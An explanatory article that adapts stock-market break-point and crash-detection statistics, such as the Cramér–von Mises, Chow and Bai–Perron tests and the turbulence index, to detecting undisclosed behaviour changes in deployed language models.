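# Using stock-market break-point and crash detection to flag sudden behaviour changes in deployed AI systems

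## What is a sudden behavioural break in a market or in a deployed AI model?

Change-point detection is the branch of statistics concerned with finding when a process starts to behave differently. Economists apply it to share prices. For instance, traders may swing from one mood to another around the date of a crash. Kukacka and Barunik (2012), in *Behavioural breaks in the heterogeneous agent model*, compared the share prices of 30 large American companies before and after such dates in five turbulent periods. Part of that mood is market sentiment, which is optimism or pessimism that the available information does not justify. More recently, computer scientists have applied similar statistics to large language models, the AI systems that answer written requests (prompts) with text. The company that runs such a model can change it overnight without telling the people who rely on it.

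Finance also has methods for measuring market turbulence and looking for signs of a coming crash. Whether any of these methods could flag a sudden change in a deployed AI model's outputs depends on what they have detected and missed in markets, and on how closely a company's change to its software resembles a change in traders' mood.

### Series, distributions and break points

A time series is a list of measurements in time order: a share's closing price each day, say, or the number of refusals when an operator sends a chatbot the same 100 prompts every morning. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the refusals over sixteen days are

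4, 6, 5, 5, 6, 4, 5, 5, 7, 8, 7, 7, 13, 7, 8, 7.

A distribution is the set of possible values and the probability of each. Nobody observes the distribution behind the refusals directly, but four numbers describe the values it produced fairly well.

| | Days 1–8 | Days 9–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 8 |
| Variance | 0.5 | 3.75 |
| Skewness | 0 | 2.07 |
| Kurtosis | 2 | 5.6 |

The mean is the average. The variance is the average squared difference from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, gives the spread in the original units. Skewness is the average cubed difference from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is zero for a symmetrical set of values and positive when a few values lie far above the rest. Kurtosis is calculated the same way with fourth powers, so it grows when some values lie unusually far from the mean on either side. The bell-shaped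 normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. According to *The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis and Its New Application*, kurtosis is not strictly a measure of how peaked a distribution is, although many people take it for one.

The single day with 13 refusals produces most of the skewness and kurtosis in the second half. If that day had 8 refusals instead, the skewness would drop to 0.52 and the kurtosis to 1.27. A comparison of these two measures across a short stretch of data may therefore reflect just one or two unusual days.

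The refusals have a break point after day 8. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which observations up to some time follow a distribution P and later observations follow a different distribution Q. "No change" means that P and Q are the same. P and Q can differ in any property, not only the mean. If the second half had alternated between 2 and 8, the mean would have stayed at 5 while the variance rose from 0.5 to 9, and an operator who tracked only averages would have missed the change.

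More data does not solve this problem. Song proves that if a measurement has the same distribution before and after a change, no test that uses only that measurement can flag the change more often than it raises false alarms. A simulation in the same review uses small tables that record how three quantities vary together. Halfway through each run, the pattern rotates without changing size. A test that used only the sizes flagged the rotation in 4.6 per cent of runs when each table was based on 12 measurements and in 3.2 per cent when it was based on 40, close to the 5 per cent expected from false alarms alone. A test that used the whole table flagged it in 72.4 per cent of runs with 12 measurements and in 100 per cent with 40.

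### Dating, detection and early warning

Dating a break means finding in hindsight when it happened. Detection means noticing it soon after it happens, and early warning means signalling it beforehand. Statisticians often divide these problems into offline and online ones. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) describes offline analysis as working back through a complete dataset, and online analysis as deciding in real time with as little delay as possible. A method can be good at one of these tasks and useless at another, as the sixteen days of refusals show.

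A simple method for dating a break tries every possible split of the series, calculates the mean on each side, and adds up the squared distances of the observations from their own side's mean. It then picks the split with the smallest total. Here it correctly picks the split after day 8, which gives a total of 34. The next best split, after day 9, gives 36.4, and no split at all gives 70. But given only the first eight days, in which nothing changed, the method still puts a break after day 1, because some split always fits best. Without a further test, it cannot distinguish a real break from noise.

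Now suppose the operator wants an alarm while the series is still running, but not one triggered by a single bad day. The rule is to raise the alarm when the average of the last four days goes above 7, which first happens on day 12. *gridcp* (2026), which describes a software package for online detection, defines the detection delay as the time from the first observation after the change to the alarm, which is three days here. The rule detects the break but dates it poorly, so an engineer who looked for the cause in what the company did on day 12 would be looking in the wrong place.

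Early warning fails on this series. The best-known warning signs rely on the idea that a system near a tipping point recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* that this should raise both the variance and the autocorrelation, which is the correlation of each value with the one before it. In the invented series, the variance is 0.5 and the autocorrelation is −0.5 in both days 1 to 4 and days 5 to 8. If the company swapped the model on the night after day 8, one would expect this lack of change, since nothing in the earlier refusals was leading up to the swap. Dakos and colleagues similarly note that when a random shock knocks a system out of its usual state, the event is likely to be unpredictable, so warning signs are less likely.

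Sophisticated methods can also be good at detecting a change but bad at dating it. Song simulated 500 sequences of 120 observations, each with a change after the 60th. One test, which links similar observations and looks for a date that few links cross, detected the change in 499 sequences but typically dated it to observation 34. A different score computed from the same links detected all 500 changes and typically dated them to observation 61.

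### What a deployed model is, and how it can change

A language model consists of its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and the software that computes with them. A provider deploys the model by running it on servers and opening an endpoint, an address where users and programs can reach it under a given name.

A deployed model often gives different answers to the same question. It builds an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores, with each probability proportional to *e*^(score/temperature). If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one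 is drawn 73 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and 88 per cent of the time at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

Even at temperature 0, a model usually doesn't give the same answer every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to the load on the server. Computers round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of adding. That order depends on how many requests the server is handling together, which varies with other people's use. The tiny differences occasionally change which token the model picks, and the text after that token then differs too. Thinking Machines asked one open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102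 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". With software that fixed the order of the sums, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also reports significant differences in responses from changing only the number or version of the graphics processors.

The model's output distribution, meaning the probabilities with which it gives each possible response to a given set of prompts, should therefore stay constant while nobody changes the model. Detecting a change requires comparing many answers from each day, since a single answer that differs from yesterday's is no evidence of one. The comparison also needs some tolerance, because changes in load slightly alter the probabilities.

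A provider can change the output distribution in at least five places.

- The weights: Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, record that the Chinese company DeepSeek has offered the name deepseek-chat continuously since May 2024 while the model behind it moved through several versions.
- The system prompt, which is the provider's standing instructions to the model: according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company, which makes the Claude models, added length limits to its coding assistant's instructions on April 16, 2026 and took them out four days later because they hurt the quality of the code.
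- Context handling, meaning which earlier parts of a conversation the model receives: Anthropic also found a bug, introduced that March, that threw away the model's older reasoning at every turn in some sessions.
- Routing, the assignment of each request to a server or a version of the model: in August 2025, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* recounts, some requests went to servers meant for much longer texts.
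- The serving software that runs the model and draws the tokens: a faulty setting that same month, Anthropic reports, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

The term "model update" covers all of these, including accidents. Providers also change models on purpose, for safety, to save money or to move to other infrastructure, and according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) they often do so without notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that developers explicitly adopt each new version of ordinary software, but a hosted model can change behind an endpoint that looks the same. Many providers offer dated versions alongside general names, but only two of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined published a central list of which dated version each general name currently refers to.

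### Turning a model's behaviour into a series

A model's behaviour is a large body of text, so somebody has to decide what to measure and how often, whereas a share price is already a number.

One approach is to send fixed test prompts at regular intervals. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, take a "fingerprint" every few hours by sending 800 short requests from an unchanging set of prompts. They convert each response into a list of numbers so that they can measure how far apart two sets of responses are. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent only the letter "x" to a total of 189 endpoints, every hour for more than four months, and asked for one token back. They also collected log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely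 tokens. Only some endpoints return these, but they carry much more information than the token alone.

The other approach uses measurements from live traffic, such as the share of users' requests that the model refuses or the average length of its answers. This needs no extra requests and covers what people actually use the model for, but what people ask can change too. If a model refuses 2 per cent of ordinary requests and 40 per cent of requests about weapons, and weapons make up 5 per cent of the traffic, the overall refusal rate is 3.9 per cent. If a news story pushes weapons requests to 15 per cent of the traffic, the rate rises to 7.7 per cent even though the model has not changed.

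Fixed prompts remove that problem but test less of the model's behaviour. A monitor that opens a fresh conversation with "x" every hour cannot detect a fault that arises only in long sessions. Market data resemble live traffic because the inputs cannot be held fixed, so a series of prices always mixes changes in how traders behave with changes in the news they are reacting to.

A monitor has to distinguish a break from drift, whichever series it uses. An abrupt break changes the distribution between one observation and the next, while drift moves it in small steps. Suppose refusals rise by 0.1 a day, from 5 to 8 over a month. Comparing the last four days with the four before them would show a difference of at most 0.4, which is easy to lose in the noise, but a comparison with the start of the month would eventually show the full 3. Chauvin and colleagues compared neighbouring windows of 24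 hourly samples, which suits abrupt breaks but could miss slow drift. Leshin and colleagues compare each new fingerprint with a fixed baseline, so drift can add up.

The distinction is less clear in practice. A provider may switch users to a new version in stages, so that the change is abrupt for each user but gradual across all users. An abrupt change can also be so small that it takes as long to detect as drift. In their own tests, Leshin and colleagues detected the replacement of one model with another at the next fingerprint, but detected a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 only after 18 fingerprints.

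## How were behavioural breaks in stock prices dated, and which could a test see?

Kukacka and Barunik took five dates from the history of financial crises and compared share prices on either side of each, rather than searching the prices for break points. The dates are Black Monday, October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.61 per cent; August 17, 1998, when Russia announced it was devaluing the rouble; the peak of the technology-heavy Nasdaq index in 2000; the attacks of September 11, 2001; and September 15, 2008, when the bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy.

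Kukacka and Barunik included an event only if it had a clear date and, in hindsight, a direct and substantial effect on the American stock market. They excluded Black Wednesday, the British currency crisis of 1992, because it lacked such an effect. They also excluded the Scandinavian banking crises of the 1990s and the Asian crisis of about 1997. If a crisis had several possible dates, they used the first, which they expected to have had the greatest psychological impact.

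One of the five dates is a misprint. Both the preprint and the 2013 version in the journal *Physica A* put the Nasdaq's peak on Friday, October 10, 2000, but that day was a Tuesday. The correct date is March 10, which fits their description of a peak on the 10th and an opening 3 per cent lower on Monday the 13th. An appendix to the journal version lists price data from February 10 to March 10 and from March 10 to April 7, so the analysis used the correct date.

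### Prices before and after the five crises

For each company, Kukacka and Barunik took the daily changes in closing price, in dollars, over the 20 trading days before the date and the 20 after. They chose short windows because they expected traders' behaviour to change most near the event. They then pooled the companies, which gave 5,519 price changes in all. Data were unavailable for some companies that had since merged or failed, so the 1987 sample covers 23 companies, the 1998 sample 28 and the later ones 29. They left out the insurer AIG, whose shares collapsed around the time of the Lehman bankruptcy.

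| Before → after | Mean | Variance | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Monday, 1987 | −0.181 → 0.022 | 0.762 → 0.484 | −6.689 → 0.484 | 72.130 → 37.126 |
| Rouble devaluation, 1998 | −0.136 → −0.096 | 0.571 → 0.914 | −1.017 → −0.721 | 8.716 → 6.566 |
| Nasdaq peak, 2000 | −0.143 → 0.208 | 1.413 → 1.744 | −0.967 → 0.178 | 12.406 → 4.710 |
| September 11, 2001 | −0.142 → −0.046 | 0.458 → 1.162 | −0.376 → −1.471 | 7.554 → 10.328 |
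| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | −0.112 → −0.295 | 1.090 → 4.744 | −0.986 → 0.273 | 7.234 → 6.603 |

The mean, variance and skewness each rose in four of the five periods, and kurtosis fell in four. The exceptions come from different crises, though, and only 1998 and 2000 show the whole pattern. Four out of five is also weak evidence of a pattern. If a statistic were equally likely to rise or fall in each crisis, it would move in the same direction in at least four of the five 37.5 per cent of the time.

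The individual changes have better support. The change in variance was significant at the 1 per cent level in all five periods, and the change in the mean was significant at the 5 per cent level or better in every period except 1998. These levels probably overstate the evidence, because the standard tests treat every price change as independent, whereas the shares of 29 large companies tend to rise and fall together on the same day. Kukacka and Barunik report no such tests for skewness or kurtosis.

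The 1987 figures depend heavily on the date that separates the "before" and "after" samples. According to the appendix, the "before" sample ends with the closing prices of October 19, so it includes the crash. The largest fall in that sample, $11.25 for one share on one day, accounts for 56 of the 72 points of kurtosis, given the sample's mean and variance. In 2001 the stock exchange closed after the attacks, and the first price change after it reopened belongs to the "after" sample. That is the only period in which skewness fell and kurtosis rose. If the 1987 "before" sample had ended a day earlier, the same pattern would probably have appeared for Black Monday.

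Kukacka and Barunik attribute the lower kurtosis to extreme price changes becoming more common in a crisis. That would normally raise kurtosis unless ordinary price changes also grew, as they did in 2008. The variance more than quadrupled, so a typical price change roughly doubled. The largest fall grew only from $6.97 to $8.63, which made it less unusual, at 3.8 standard deviations below the mean instead of 6.6. The largest rise grew from $2.86 to $11.02, which made it more unusual, and kurtosis fell by only 9 per cent.

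As a check, they repeated the comparison with 40 days on each side, and again with only the 15 companies that stayed in the index throughout. Neither change made a significant difference. But every version used the same five events, so none could show whether an ordinary date would have produced a similar pattern.

### The Brock–Hommes model

Researchers cannot tell from historical prices whether traders changed their behaviour on a given day. In a simulated market, the experimenter makes the change and so knows when it happened. Kukacka and Barunik used a model that the economists William Brock and Cars Hommes published in 1998.

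Hommes and Wagener (2008), in *Complex Evolutionary Systems in Behavioral Finance*, set the model out step by step. It starts from a share's fundamental price, which is the value today of all the dividends investors expect it to pay. The model then tracks *x*, the market price minus the fundamental price. Each trader forecasts the next value of *x* with one of several simple rules of the form

*f* = *g x*ₜ₋₁ + *b*.

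Here *g* is the trend and *b* is the bias. A trader with a positive *g* expects a gap between the price and its fundamental value to persist or grow, and one with a negative *g* expects it to reverse. A trader with a positive *b* is optimistic whatever the price has been doing. Fundamentalists have *g* = *b* = 0, so they expect the price to return to its fundamental value. The rules use yesterday's price because traders must forecast before they know today's.

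The forecasts then determine the price:

*R x*ₜ = *n*₁*f*₁ + *n*₂*f*₂ + … + *ε*ₜ.

Each *n* is the fraction of traders using a rule, *ε* is random noise, and *R* (1.1 in these simulations) is 1 plus the interest rate on a safe investment. Today's gap is therefore the average forecast, discounted by the interest rate, plus noise.

Finally, traders switch towards rules that have recently made money. A rule's latest profit is

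*U* = (*x*ₜ₋₁ − *R x*ₜ₋₂)(*f* − *R x*ₜ₋₂),

where *f* is the forecast the rule gave when traders last bought or sold. The first bracket is what the share earned beyond the safe interest rate. The second is the number of shares the rule recommended holding, with a negative number meaning a bet against the share. The fraction of traders who use a rule next is proportional to *e*^(*βU*). The number *β*, called the intensity of choice, measures how strongly traders respond to differences in profit. As Hommes (2005) explains in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, at *β* = 0 the fractions stay equal whatever happens, and with an infinite *β* everyone uses the most profitable rule.

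Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the last three values of *x* were 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and that traders choose between the fundamentalist rule and a trend rule with *g* = 1.3 and *b* = 0. The share earned 0.6 − 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 more than the safe rate. Traders using the trend rule had forecast 0.65, so they held 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.1 shares and made 0.005. Fundamentalists had forecast 0, so they bet against the share and lost 0.0275. If *β* is 60, then 88 per cent of traders now use the trend rule and, without noise, *x* rises again to 0.62. If *β* is 5, only 54 per cent use it and *x* drops to 0.38.

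This feedback can cause crashes by itself. Hommes and Wagener simulate a market in which fundamentalists pay for information and trend followers do not. Bubbles form while trend followers dominate, and prices crash suddenly when fundamentalists take over, even though the rules and *β* stay the same. Such breaks are endogenous, meaning that they build up through feedback inside the system. A sudden change in prices therefore does not prove that traders have adopted new rules.

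The model's realism is uncertain. *Estimation of financial agent-based models with simulated maximum likelihood* (Kukacka and Barunik, 2017) later fitted it to data from major world markets. It found statistically significant trend and bias parameters but no significant estimate of *β*, which governs switching. This does not rule out switching, because in many such studies the fit hardly changes when *β* does. But the simulations are better evidence of what a statistical test can detect than of what traders were thinking in 1987.

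### Three changes injected on day 126

Each simulated market ran for 250 days with five forecasting rules. Kukacka and Barunik drew each rule's trend and bias from normal distributions with a mean of zero and standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.3, respectively. From day 126 they added one of three changes in behaviour.

- Herding: the fifth rule stops using its own trend and bias and copies those of the previous day's most profitable rule.
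- Overconfidence: traders exaggerate their own trend, bias or both by between 5 and 50 per cent. Optimists become more optimistic and pessimists more pessimistic.
- Market sentiment: the average from which the trend, bias or both are drawn moves up or down, by between a tenth of a standard deviation and a whole one. A positive shift in bias makes traders more optimistic overall.

They discarded the first and last 25 days of each run, leaving 100 days on each side of the change. They then compared the full 100 days before the change with the 100 days after it, and separately compared the last 20 days before with the first 20 after.

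The results count cases "out of 100 runs", but each case is probably a batch of runs. *β* takes ten values between 5 and 500, and the strength of the change appears to take ten as well, making 100 combinations. Herding has no strength to vary, so it is less clear how its 100 cases arise. Kukacka and Barunik also give the size of each 20-day sample as 2,000 observations, which matches 100 runs of 20 days. If so, each case compares 2,000 simulated days before the change with 2,000 after it. A real market provides only one run, and the test would miss more changes with just 20 days of that run on each side.

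### What the Cramér–von Mises test detected

The test they used, the Cramér–von Mises test, is a two-sample test: it asks whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. For any value *z*, let *F*(*z*) be the fraction of the first sample at or below *z*, and *G*(*z*) the same fraction of the second sample. If the samples contain *m* and *n* observations, the test statistic is

*T* = *mn*/(*m* + *n*)² × the sum of [*F*(*z*) − *G*(*z*)]² over all *m* + *n* observations.

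In large samples, a *T* above about 0.46 counts as a difference at the 5 per cent level. For the first eight and last eight days of refusals in the earlier example, *T* is 1.28.

The table gives the number of cases, out of 100, in which the mean or variance rose and in which the test found no significant difference.

| Injected change | Mean rose | Variance rose | Missed, 20-day windows | Missed, 100-day windows |
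|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | 78 | 39 | 61 | 4 |
| Overconfidence in bias | 47 | 97 | 18 | 2 |
| Overconfidence in trend | 52 | 94 | 98 | 58 |
| Positive sentiment in bias | 100 | 79 | 3 | 0 |
| Positive sentiment in trend | 47 | 99 | 46 | 17 |
| Negative sentiment in bias | 2 | 75 | 3 | 0 |

The test was best at detecting sentiment that acted on bias, which moves every trader's expectations in the same direction and so shifts the whole distribution of prices. Its ability to detect herding depended mostly on how much data it had. It missed herding in 61 cases with the short windows but in only 4 with the long ones.

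With overconfidence in trend, the variance rose in 94 cases, by an average of 146 per cent over all 100, yet the test missed the change in 98. Kukacka and Barunik conclude that this kind of overconfidence "does not change the distribution of generated data at all", but their own figures contradict that. Failing to find a significant difference does not show that there is none, and with the longer windows the test did find one in 42 cases.

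Part of the explanation is that the test measures the gap between two curves, and a change in spread opens only a small gap. If two symmetrical distributions have the same centre, half of each lies below it, so the curves meet there and can never be more than 50 percentage points apart. For normal distributions, doubling the variance separates the curves by at most 8 points, while moving the mean by one standard deviation separates them by up to 38.

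*Simulation Studies For Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Methods For Univariate Data* (2024) compared two distributions with the same mean, skewness and kurtosis but different variances. The Cramér–von Mises test detected the difference in 16 per cent of trials, and the Epps–Singleton test, which compares averages of sines and cosines of the data, detected it in 77 per cent. *A rank-based Cramér-von-Mises-type test for two samples* (2018) likewise found that a test related to Cramér–von Mises was better at detecting changes in location than in scale.

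But the test's weakness at detecting changes in spread can't be the whole explanation, because overconfidence in bias also raised the variance without consistently moving the mean, and the test missed it in only 18 cases. The price equation suggests why overconfidence in bias and overconfidence in trend differ. If one rule dominates, the gap *x* settles near *b*/(*R* − *g*), where *b* is the bias and *g* the trend. Exaggerating the bias by 50 per cent therefore makes the gap 50 per cent larger in every run. Exaggerating the trend by 50 per cent hardly changes most runs but produces very large values in a few. With *b* = 0.3 and a trend of 0.2, the gap grows from 0.33 to 0.375, but with a trend of 0.7 it eventually grows from 0.75 to 6.

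Enormous values in a few runs can dominate the variance while barely affecting the Cramér–von Mises test, which depends on how many observations lie below each value, not how far below or above it they are. Suppose observations come from a normal distribution centred on zero, and one in a hundred, picked at random, is multiplied by 20. The variance rises about fivefold, but the cumulative distribution changes by no more than half a percentage point at any value.

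The kurtosis figures fit this account. Overconfidence in trend raised kurtosis by an average of 557 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for overconfidence in bias. In another version of the simulation, Kukacka and Barunik had traders judge rules on their average profit over up to 20 days instead of one. Overconfidence in trend then raised kurtosis by only 29 per cent, and the test missed it in 15 cases instead of 98.

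*Change-point tests under local alternatives for long-range dependent processes* (2015) calls the Cramér–von Mises test an "omnibus" test, meaning that it can detect any kind of change in the distribution, given enough data. The amount of data required varies enormously with the kind of change.

In the simulated markets without any injected change, the test found no difference in any of the 100 cases, whereas a test at the 5 per cent level should raise about five false alarms. The "before" and "after" samples came from the same runs with the same rules, which probably made them more alike than independent samples would be. That similarity would also have made real changes harder to detect.

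Kukacka and Barunik conclude that positive sentiment acting on bias best matches the five real crises. It raised the mean in all 100 cases and skewness in 96, but it lowered kurtosis in only 36, whereas kurtosis fell in four of the five crises. Optimism after a crash is also odd. They suggest that prices rebound once the worst is over, but part of the apparent optimism in 1987 comes from counting the crash itself as part of the "before" period.

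### What a supplied date can establish

*Cramer-von Mises tests for Change Points* (2020) notes that any two-sample test will do if the possible change point is specified in advance. The analyst makes only one comparison, so the result doesn't need the correction that a search over many dates would. But a significant result only shows that the two windows differ, not that the date is right. If someone wrongly placed the break in the refusals after day 10 instead of day 8, the means would still differ, at 5.5 before and 8.2 after. A significant result also doesn't identify the cause, since the days around a crisis also bring real news about companies' prospects.

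Kukacka and Barunik also chose only famous crashes. Their second criterion required a substantial effect on the market, so they were bound to find unusual price movements near their dates. The sample omits alarming events that barely moved the market, changes of mood that ended without a crash, and crises that built up too gradually to have a date. It also includes no ordinary dates for comparison, so we cannot calculate how often the same method would find a "behavioural break" when nothing special had happened. Variance often differs between neighbouring months anyway, because markets have calm and turbulent periods.

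The AI counterpart is a before-and-after comparison around a known release date. An operator could send a model the same prompts for 20 days before and 20 days after the provider announces a new version, then run a two-sample test on the refusals or answer lengths. This is a reasonable way to measure what a release changed, and the operator can collect many answers a day, whereas a stock has only one closing price. The operator should run the same comparison on dates without a release, and include releases that nobody complained about. An operator worried that a few answers have become extremely long should also count those directly, because a Cramér–von Mises test on length could easily miss them.

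The date and the window can still be wrong. A provider may announce a version on one day and move users to it over the following week, which puts some of the old model's answers in the "after" sample. The window can also outlast a temporary change. Anthropic kept its length limits in the coding assistant's instructions for only four days in April 2026, so a 20-day "after" window starting on April 16 would have contained about sixteen days without them. Users also cannot run this comparison for a change that the provider has not disclosed.

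## How does finance find a break when nobody supplies the date?

A user who suspects an undisclosed model update has a series of measurements but no date at which to split it. Economists have the same problem, because nobody announces when traders' mood changes, and they use three kinds of method to address it. Structural-break tests search a series for the date when a statistical relationship changed. The turbulence index scores each day by how unusual its combination of movements is. The Phillips–Shi–Yu test looks for periods in which prices grow explosively. No published study appears to have applied any of them to a deployed language model's outputs, so the AI examples below are hypothetical.

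### Structural-break tests

The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, still needs a date. The analyst fits one regression to the whole series, then fits the same regression separately to the data before and after the date. If SSR stands for the sum of squared errors that a regression leaves, the test statistic is

*F* = [(SSR_whole − SSR_before − SSR_after) / *k*] ÷ [(SSR_before + SSR_after) / (*T* − 2*k*)],

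where *T* is the number of observations and *k* the number of coefficients in the regression. The top line measures how much the split improves the fit, and the bottom line measures the error that remains. For the sixteen days of refusals the simplest regression is just an average, so *k* is 1. Splitting after day 8 reduces the squared errors from 70 to 34, so *F* is 36 ÷ (34/14), or 14.8. Anything above 4.6 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

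The Chow test compares regressions, so it can detect a change in a relationship as well as a change in an average. This helps with live traffic, where the mix of requests can change. In the earlier example, the model refused 2 per cent of ordinary requests and 40 per cent of those about weapons, so the overall refusal rate, in per cent, is 2 + 0.38 × the percentage of requests that are about weapons. A surge in weapons requests raises the overall rate without changing the 2 or the 0.38, but an update that makes the model more cautious changes at least one of them.

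When nobody supplies a date, the analyst can calculate *F* at every possible date and keep the largest value. The largest of many values is often high by chance, so the threshold has to be higher. It rises from 3.8 to about 8.6 when the analyst tests for a change in the average of a long series and leaves out the first and last 15 per cent of dates. The largest *F* for the refusals would still exceed 8.6, although that threshold isn't reliable for a series of only sixteen days.

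The econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. For a given number of breaks *m*, their method picks the dates *T*₁, …, *T*ₘ that minimise the total squared error across all segments. To choose *m*, the analyst can start with no breaks and add one at a time while each addition improves the fit significantly. The analyst therefore chooses the number of breaks separately from their dates, and the choice of number is usually more fragile.

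*Narrative Intensity and Stock Market Instability* (2021) applies both tests to the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. It runs the Chow test on periods picked in advance from corporate news, and the Bai–Perron test without any preset dates. The breaks in returns, volatility and fund flows were "at least somewhat aligned" with the periods picked from the news.

### Why the search is late

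Analysts leave out dates near the ends of a series because a segment with very few observations can fit them almost perfectly. For example, if the Bai–Perron method can use one-day segments on the refusal data, the best pair of breaks falls just before and just after day 13, which had 13 refusals. The squared error is 18.9, but the method misses the real change after day 8. If every segment must last at least three days, the best pair falls after days 8 and 12, with a squared error of 29.5.

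This protection delays the correct dating of a break. Suppose an operator searches the past year of daily measurements and requires each segment to contain at least 15 per cent of them, or 55 days. The search cannot place a break at the date of an update until 55 days later. A large change may make the test significant sooner, but the estimated date will then be too early, because the true date is not yet among the candidate dates.

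A shorter window reduces the delay but gives the test less data. It would also be the only way to isolate a brief change, because each segment must fill a minimum share of the window. Even with a minimum of 10 per cent, Anthropic's length limits, which lasted four days, could form their own segment only in a window of 40 days or less.

### Investor sentiment before and after 2001

Han, Sakkas and colleagues (2022), in *Persistence of investor sentiment and market mispricing*, used the Bai–Perron method to look for changes in American investor sentiment from July 1965 to December 2018. Their data came from a monthly index by the economists Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler, which combines several market measures thought to reflect sentiment.

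They were interested in how long bouts of optimism or pessimism last, so they looked for a break in persistence. Their regression was

Δ*S*ₜ = *c* + *ρS*ₜ₋₁ + *β*₁Δ*S*ₜ₋₁ + … + *β*₆Δ*S*ₜ₋₆ + *ε*ₜ,

where *S* is the index and Δ*S* its change since the previous month. If *ρ* is zero, sentiment has no tendency to return to its average. If *ρ* is −0.1, about a tenth of any gap closes each month. Han and colleagues let *c* and *ρ* change at a break but held the other coefficients fixed, so that *ρ* would absorb any change in persistence.

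The search found one break, in January 2001, near the end of the dot-com bubble. The test statistic for one break against none was 26.47, above the 5 per cent threshold of 22.62. The statistic for adding a second break was 19.31, just below its threshold of 20.04. The share of sentiment carried over from one month to the next, 1 + *ρ*, fell from 0.985 to 0.898. Leaving aside the six short-run terms, this means a bout of optimism took about 46 months to fade by half before the break and about six months afterwards.

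The date is fairly robust. Han and colleagues found the same month with a different sentiment index, and September 2001 after removing the part of the index that economic conditions explain. The number of breaks is less certain. When they reduced the minimum segment length from 10 to 5 per cent of the sample, they also found breaks in November 1968 and March 1998 with some methods. When they assumed that sentiment alternates between periods when it tends to return to its average and periods when it does not, they found another calm period from April 1980 to September 1995.

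The cause is even less certain. Han and colleagues suggest that arbitrage, in which traders profit from wrong prices and so help to correct them, had become cheaper and more common. Their measures of this rose over decades, so they fit the direction of the change better than its timing.

The same search would have been very slow as a monitor. Each segment had to cover at least 10 per cent of the sample, and the data started in July 1965, so the search could not have placed a break in January 2001 until around the start of 2005. For the same reason, the published analysis could not have found a break in the last five years of its sample.

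### Breaks in the correlations between shares

A Bayesian search gives every possible date a probability instead of picking a single best one. *Efficient Multi-Change Point Analysis to decode Economic Crisis Information* (2023) applies this to the average correlation between the shares of 249 companies in the S&P 500 from 1992 to 2012. The average is high when most shares rise and fall together. The analysis fits the series with straight lines that join at the break points, tries every combination of break dates on a thinned version of the data, and weights each combination by how well it fits.

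The most likely break dates clustered around the dot-com bubble, the bursting of the American housing bubble at the end of 2006, the Lehman bankruptcy and the European debt crisis. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the analysis compares the dates with more than 30 events, several of which lasted a year or more, and many dates would fall near one of them by chance.

The study also repeated the search with data that stopped shortly before or after a crisis began. The calculation assumed exactly one break and, with data from before the dot-com boom, put it in 1995. The break moved to January 1999 only when data up to June 1 of that year were added. The method generally needed 80 to 100 trading days, or four to five months, after a crisis began, so the study says it cannot serve as a predictor.

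For a deployed model, the obvious series for a structural-break test are the daily number of refusals to fixed prompts and the average log probability of a fixed set of answers. The test suits lasting changes in the average. It would miss a change in spread alone unless the operator also ran it on the squared distances from the average. An investigator could use it to get a good estimate of when a model changed several months ago, but an operator could not use it to detect whether the model changed last night.

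### The turbulence index

The investment researchers Mark Kritzman and Yuanzhen Li introduced the turbulence index in 2010 to measure how unusual a day's returns are when taken together. Its formula is much older. The statistician Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis developed it to compare human skulls. For a set of assets,

*d* = (*y* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*y* − *μ*),

where *y* is the list of today's returns and *μ* the list of their past averages. *Σ* is the covariance matrix, a table with each asset's variance on the diagonal and, elsewhere, a number for each pair that combines their correlation with their standard deviations. Multiplying by its inverse, *Σ*⁻¹, reduces the score for movements that are common in the past data and increases it for movements that are rare.

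With two assets the formula becomes simple. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are today's returns, measured in standard deviations from their averages, and *r* is the correlation, then

*d* = (*z*₁² + *z*₂² − 2*r z*₁*z*₂) / (1 − *r*²).

Suppose both assets have an average return of zero, a daily standard deviation of 1 per cent and a correlation of 0.8. On a day when both rise by 2 per cent, *d* is (4 + 4 − 6.4)/0.36, or about 4.4. On a day when one rises by 2 per cent and the other falls by 2 per cent, *d* is (4 + 4 + 6.4)/0.36, or 40. Each asset moves by the same amount on both days, but *d* is higher on the second because the assets usually move together. The gap between their returns has a standard deviation of only about 0.63 percentage points, and on the second day the gap is 4 points, more than six times that.

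If returns were normally distributed, a score of 4.4 or more would occur on about one day in nine, and a score of 40 or more about once in 500 million days. Real returns have many more extreme values, so an analyst should set the threshold from past scores.

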